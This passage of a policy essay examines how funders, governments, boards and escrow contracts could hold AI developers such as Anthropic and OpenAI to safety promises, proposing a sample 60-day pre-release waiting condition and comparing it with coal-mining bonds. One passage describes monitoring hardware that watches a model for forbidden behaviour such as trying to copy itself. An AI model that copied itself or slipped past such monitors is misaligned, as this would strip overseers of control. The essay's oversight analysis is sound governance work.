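The memorandum has no penalty, clawback or reversion clause. If OpenAI broke it, the attorney general would have to ask the court for an order. An order could be more useful than a fine, because a judge can require a company to restore a committee's powers, and defying the order would be contempt of court. But 21 days' notice is not a veto, and the non-profit keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board may give up.

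An attorney general owns no shares in OpenAI and so has less to lose than an investor by enforcing, but the office has other interests. The memorandum mentions the thousands of jobs OpenAI provides in California, and its first undertaking is to keep the company's headquarters there. Voters elect the attorneys general in both states, and a successor could be less committed to the agreement or consent to end it.

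The undertakings also protect the safety committee's power to stop a release, but they don't specify when the committee must use it. Weissman, a critic, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business. An attorney general would have a strong case if OpenAI abolished the committee. But if the committee approved a dangerous model, the attorney general would probably have to prove that its members had ignored the mission or failed in their duties as directors, which is much harder than proving that they made a bad decision.

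## Who has enough leverage, and what would a workable safety condition look like?

The attorneys general could extract promises from OpenAI because the company needed them not to oppose its restructuring. To get similar promises, a private funder has to control something a developer needs as much. A funder would now struggle to find such leverage over Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026 and holds far more money than any single funder is likely to offer.

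### Anthropic's cash and votes

Anthropic raised about $91.6 billion from the public in its IPO and sold another $26.0 billion of non-voting shares to seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft (Anthropic, 2026). It will keep about $117 billion of this after fees, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand before the listing. Together, that makes nearly $250 billion, less whatever it has spent since.

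About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments falls due in the year from the end of September, and the company could pay all of it from its reserves. A funder that withheld a $10 billion tranche would be holding back a sum equal to about 4% of the money Anthropic already has. Anthropic can also replace an investor more cheaply now that its shares trade publicly. If it could sell $10 billion of new shares 3% below the price the funder had agreed, losing the funder would cost it only about $0.3 billion.

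A funder would have had much more leverage over Anthropic in the first half of 2025. The company spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in those months, so it could not have kept operating without outside money. A year later, those costs had fallen to 55% of revenue, according to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

The listing also led investors to pay some conditional money early. The chip designer AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic received and installed its chips. It instead paid $2.5 billion at the listing, which replaced the first $2.5 billion tied to those milestones. Google's $10 billion purchase similarly halved the $20 billion that Anthropic could later request from it if conditions were met. These conditions were commercial, but a funder eager to buy shares could give up a safety condition in the same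 way.

Investors could regain leverage in a long slump. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic has $895.4 billion of computing commitments and made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter on revenue of $17.0 billion. Its reserves cover little more than a quarter of those commitments. If investors lost interest in AI for two years, a funder with cash could demand a great deal, though Anthropic would probably try to renegotiate once the market recovered, as biotech firms did.

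Public shareholders have little control over Anthropic. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the general vote, which elects three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, although one of those seats needs additional approval. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year. Buying 10% of the shares sold in the listing alone would have cost about $9.4 billion, and many other voting shares exist.

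But cash and founder control could also help Anthropic keep a promise. Shareholders who wanted an early release could not vote the founders out. Sharma suggests that boards work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. Three months of Anthropic's commitments, at the current year's average, come to about $18 billion, or 7% of its reserves. In 2023 the company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It can now afford one, so a shortage of money is unlikely to be the reason if it refuses.

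### What each funder could withhold

#### Cloud suppliers

A cloud company can cut off a developer's access to chips, which would hurt the developer faster than losing any investment. But the supplier would lose money too. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed at least $276.2 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as they deliver it. Amazon's share is $110 billion over about ten years. If Anthropic spread that spending evenly, a three-month suspension would cost Amazon about $2.8 billion in sales.

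Amazon also owns 14.6% of Anthropic, which gives it a reason to be lenient, since it would lose $14.6 billion if Anthropic's value fell by $100 billion. It recorded a $16.8 billion gain on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*) and marked up its preferred shares by $50.5 billion in the second (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*). Google owns 13.4% and has the same reason to be lenient, but it also sells competing models and might welcome an excuse to slow Anthropic down.

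A supplier could instead delay new chips and leave the existing ones running. That would slow work on the next model without cutting off Claude's customers, and the supplier would lose less. Zinner notes that suppliers already have contractual rights over financing and unpaid rent, but that having these rights doesn't show they have used them to pressure Anthropic.

#### Governments

A government has little leverage as a customer. The $200 million ceiling on the Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic equals about 26 hours of the company's third-quarter revenue, so the Pentagon had to rely on its power over Anthropic's other customers.

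To influence a rich company, a subsidy would have to be enormous or take a form the company can't easily buy, such as faster permits for power plants and data centres. Governments have a better reason than most funders to enforce a safety condition, because their citizens would bear much of the harm. But they may also fear falling behind other countries, and the next government may have different priorities.

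#### Lenders

Lenders have more reason to be cautious than shareholders do. If an early release succeeds, a lender still gets only its interest, while a disaster could leave the loan unpaid. But that caution extends only to harms that threaten repayment. Broadcom accepts Anthropic's notes as rent for its chips, but it also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November, so it profits from fast growth too. A developer with large reserves could also repay a lender that became too demanding.

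#### Donors

A developer stands to lose nearly the full value of a grant, but few foundations could afford one large enough to sway a company with about $250 billion. Charities that own shares don't necessarily control the votes attached to them. Rijo reports that two charitable shareholders have irrevocably given their votes to Dario Amodei. A donor might achieve more by paying for the evaluators and experts who check whether a developer has kept its promises.

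#### Boards

A board can stop a release directly, without putting money at stake. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees who choose most of the directors as financially disinterested. But Mowshowitz concludes from the original filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees.

Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and a senior safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Sharma explains that the board and the trust must both approve the assessment if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risks its rivals already create. A funder could ask for the same double approval before every major release, which would require Anthropic's managers to give up some authority instead of money.

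### Proposals so far

A government that put money in escrow could wait until it got the money back and then break its promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that the government could instead deposit something it can keep using, such as AI chips in another country. It would run the chips remotely for as long as it complied, and the host country could seize or destroy them after a breach.

Putting chips under a neutral operator's control might suit a company even better than a government. A developer can't spend cash held in escrow, but it could keep training models on chips in a data centre that the operator controlled. The operator would need the right to suspend access and no stake in the developer's success, which rules out most of the developer's current suppliers.

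The paper suggests increasing the deposit as the economy grows, so that it doesn't become trivial to a country that powerful AI has made much richer. A contract with a company could set the deposit as a share of revenue. The paper also warns that a government with powerful AI might take its deposit back by force. A company would be more likely to use lawyers than force, so the contract should state clearly who owns the deposit after a breach.

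Another proposal, meant for AI safety philanthropy, would automate the decision to pay. Money would stay in escrow until a developer supplied cryptographic proof of how it had used its chips. Hardware identifiers and power readings would reveal hidden chips, and an isolated program would monitor the model for forbidden behaviour, such as trying to copy itself. Any violation would freeze the money within milliseconds. Nobody could waive the condition out of sympathy or self-interest, so r would be close to 1.

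Much of the necessary hardware is still at an early stage, and sensors can measure how many chips a developer used but not how good its safety research was. Freezing payments quickly is also less useful than it seems, because a freeze doesn't stop a model, and a false alarm could cut off an innocent developer before anyone had checked it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation that would require developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators, who are independent experts with roughly the same access as employees. He also proposes a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators and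 will try a 14-day wait. Amodei hopes to formalise these voluntary steps over time.

A funder could make its money conditional on the developer using evaluators and observing a waiting period. Evaluators would make breaches easier to discover, and a waiting period is easier to check than a promise of adequate safety.

Other proposals rely on customers or courts. Sharma advises companies that buy AI to negotiate notice when a promised protection changes and, where possible, a right to leave the contract. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed compulsory insurance, along with punitive damages for accidents that nearly became catastrophes. A developer would pay before a catastrophe happened, but only after some harm, and a court would have to estimate how bad the accident might have been.

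### A sample condition

The terms below tie funding to a version of Amodei's waiting period that also covers public release. All the numbers are invented. Suppose a developer gains $50 million for each day that it uses or sells a new model early, so skipping a 60-day wait is worth $3 billion. A funder that owns no shares in the developer places $5 billion in escrow for each new model.

| Term | Sample wording |
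|---|---|
| Promise | For 60 days after giving the evaluators a finished frontier model, the developer will not release it or use it to develop other models |
| Evidence | Embedded evaluators can read the computing records and the logs of who used the model, and staff can report directly to the panel |
| Judge | A panel of three experts with no financial ties to either side, paid from a separate fund, can open an inquiry itself |
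| Deadline | The panel decides by day 75 |
| Time to cure | Five working days for missing records, none for early use or release |
| Payment | $5 billion for a full wait, less $500 million for any breach and $75 million for each day skipped |
| Waivers | Only the panel can grant one, only before the 60 days begin, and it must publish its reasons |
| Forfeited money | It goes to a fund for independent safety research, which cannot bring complaints |

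Suppose the panel has an 80% chance of establishing a breach and, if it does, a 90% chance of enforcing the condition. Suppose also that a developer that complies has a 5% chance of losing the $5 billion by mistake. The developer's expected loss is then $3.6 billion if it skips the whole wait and $0.25 billion if it complies. Skipping therefore adds $3.35 billion to its expected loss, slightly more than the $3 billion it gains. Skipping a single day adds about $160 million to the expected loss and gains the developer $50 million.

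The developer also has a reason to sign. It expects to receive $4.75 billion in return for a delay that costs it $3 billion.

#### Manipulation

The developer could avoid the wait by calling each new model a minor update. The contract should therefore measure improvement from the last model that completed a wait, using tests that the panel chooses. It should also cover any model trained on a new model's outputs. Otherwise, the developer could pass the new abilities to a smaller model and use that instead.

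A developer could also game the condition by handing over a half-finished model to start the 60 days, then continuing to train it. The evaluators could record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, and any later change would restart the 60 days unless the panel accepted it as a safety fix.

Secret internal use is harder to prevent. If the panel's chance of establishing a breach fell from 80% to below about 72%, skipping the whole wait would be profitable. The condition therefore depends on evaluators who understand the developer's systems well enough to notice missing records. The developer could also comply fully and do nothing useful for 60 days, unless some of the money depended on fixing the problems the evaluators found.

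#### Renegotiation

If the chance of enforcement fell from 90% to 50%, the $5 billion would no longer deter the breach, and the funder would need about $8.6 billion at stake. The sample terms are meant to keep that chance high. The funder has no shares to protect and can't grant a waiver, and the escrow agent automatically sends forfeited money to the research fund.

The panel could still back down, and the two sides could sign a weaker agreement for the next model. The funder could make that harder by placing $15 billion, enough for three models, in escrow at the start, under a trust that neither side can revoke. If public money was involved, this would also protect the condition from a change of government.

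#### Holdup

The funder can't stop a payment and gets nothing back after a breach, so it can't offer the developer a waiver in exchange for something else. The developer could threaten to leave the agreement unless it got more money for the next model, but the funder could let it leave and lose little, much as NASA did with Rocketplane Kistler.

The panel's three members, however, would control $5 billion, and both the developer and the research fund would have a motive to influence them. If the chance of a mistaken forfeiture rose from 5% to 15%, the developer would no longer gain by complying, because it would too often lose the money anyway. A quick appeal to a second panel would help, with the money staying in escrow until that panel decided.

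#### The price

The bigger problem is the cost. If the developer built two such models a year, the funder would spend $10 billion a year to make one company wait a total of 120 days. The developer may also gain far more than $3 billion from a breach. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI. If a developer valued a 60-day head start at $30 billion, the funder would need about $45 billion for each model.

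### When the developer posts the money

The developer could make the deposit itself and get it back if it complied. If the escrow account earned 4% a year and the developer could have earned 10% elsewhere, locking up $5 billion for 75 days would cost it about $62 million. Nobody would have to pay the developer to comply. But it would give up the $3 billion gain from moving early without compensation, so it would probably need a legal duty or some other strong reason to sign.

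A 1977 US federal law requires coal companies to post a bond before they open a surface mine. The bond must cover the regulator's cost of restoring the land if the company doesn't. The regulator can release up to 60% once the company has refilled and reshaped the land and controlled the drainage, and more once plants are growing. It releases the rest only when the company's responsibility for the land ends, usually at least five years after the last planting, or ten in dry regions.

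A safety deposit could work the same way. The developer might get back $3 billion when the panel confirmed that it had waited, another $1 billion after a year and the last $1 billion after two years, provided nobody had discovered a hidden breach. Like a clawback, this would leave time for evidence to emerge, but nobody would have to recover money the developer had already spent.

The coal system also had an important weakness. Regulators let companies that passed certain financial tests "self-bond", or promise to pay from their own resources without setting any money aside. Three of the largest producers, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with well over $1 billion of these promises outstanding. Alpha had $411 million of self-bonds in Wyoming, but the state settled for a $61 million priority claim during the bankruptcy.

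The reorganised companies later replaced most of these promises with outside guarantees, so the public avoided the worst losses. Even so, GAO suggested in 2018 that Congress consider ending self-bonding.

Even with Anthropic's reserves, a self-bond could be risky, because the coal companies had also passed their regulators' tests. A deposit of the developer's own shares has a similar flaw. If a breach caused a scandal that halved the share price, a $5 billion deposit would be worth only $2.5 billion just when the developer had to forfeit it. Cash or a guarantee from an outside company would be safer. The guarantor would also have a reason to monitor the developer. A $5 billion guarantee is well below the $20 billion that Trout thought the insurance market could cover for one company.

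Mining bonds can also pay for repairs. If a coal company abandons a mine, the regulator can use the money to hire someone else to restore the land. A safety deposit can't reverse the release of a model that the public has already downloaded, so it has to prevent the breach. Its size should therefore depend on what the developer would gain from breaking its promise, which is much harder to estimate than the cost of restoring land.

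### What if rivals are not bound?

A developer that waits while its rivals carry on may lose its lead to someone less careful, which is the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pause commitment in February 2026. Money can compensate a developer for lost sales, but not for losing a lead that it believes makes the world safer. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but wants the other measures to apply to the whole industry.

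How much a developer loses by waiting depends on the length of the wait and the size of its lead. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait, applied to every model improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Using the 14-day wait throughout would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that under the longer wait a developer six months ahead could keep some of its lead, while one two months ahead might not.

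Amodei thinks companies also adopt good practices without being forced to. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This is one chief executive's account, and companies may be quicker to copy a practice that helps them recruit than to put up a deposit that could cost them billions.

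A contract could avoid binding one developer alone by taking effect only when enough others had signed. For example, if the deposits took effect once four of the five leading American developers had posted them, none of the four would have to go first. They would still worry about the fifth, so the contract might suspend the wait if a rival that hadn't signed was about to overtake them. The panel should decide when this exception applies, whereas Anthropic could decide for itself under a similar exception in its old policy.

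Suppliers could also impose the same terms on all their customers. Nvidia and the large cloud companies each serve several developers, so a standard clause in their contracts would cover much of the industry. But an agreement among competing suppliers to withhold chips could break competition law unless the government approved it. Google makes its own chips and models, so it would need someone else to enforce the clause against it.

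A law could bind every AI developer in a country, as the mining law binds coal companies. A coal company can't undercut its domestic competitors by refusing to post a bond, because it needs one to get a permit. A government could similarly require a deposit before a developer trained or released a frontier model. Amodei wants federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but adds that liability isn't enough by itself because the incentives are misaligned. A deposit could partly address this, because the developer would lose it for breaking a rule even if nobody had yet been harmed.

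American law would not bind developers in China. Amodei answers, and Mowshowitz agrees, that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. This is plausible for a delay of two or three months, provided that the American lead is longer than the delay.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead is far shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If he is right, a deposit could help developers keep to a short wait, but a longer wait would need an agreement between governments. Those governments would face the problems that *Demonstrating Restraint* describes, including how to hold a deposit so that a powerful country can't take it back.
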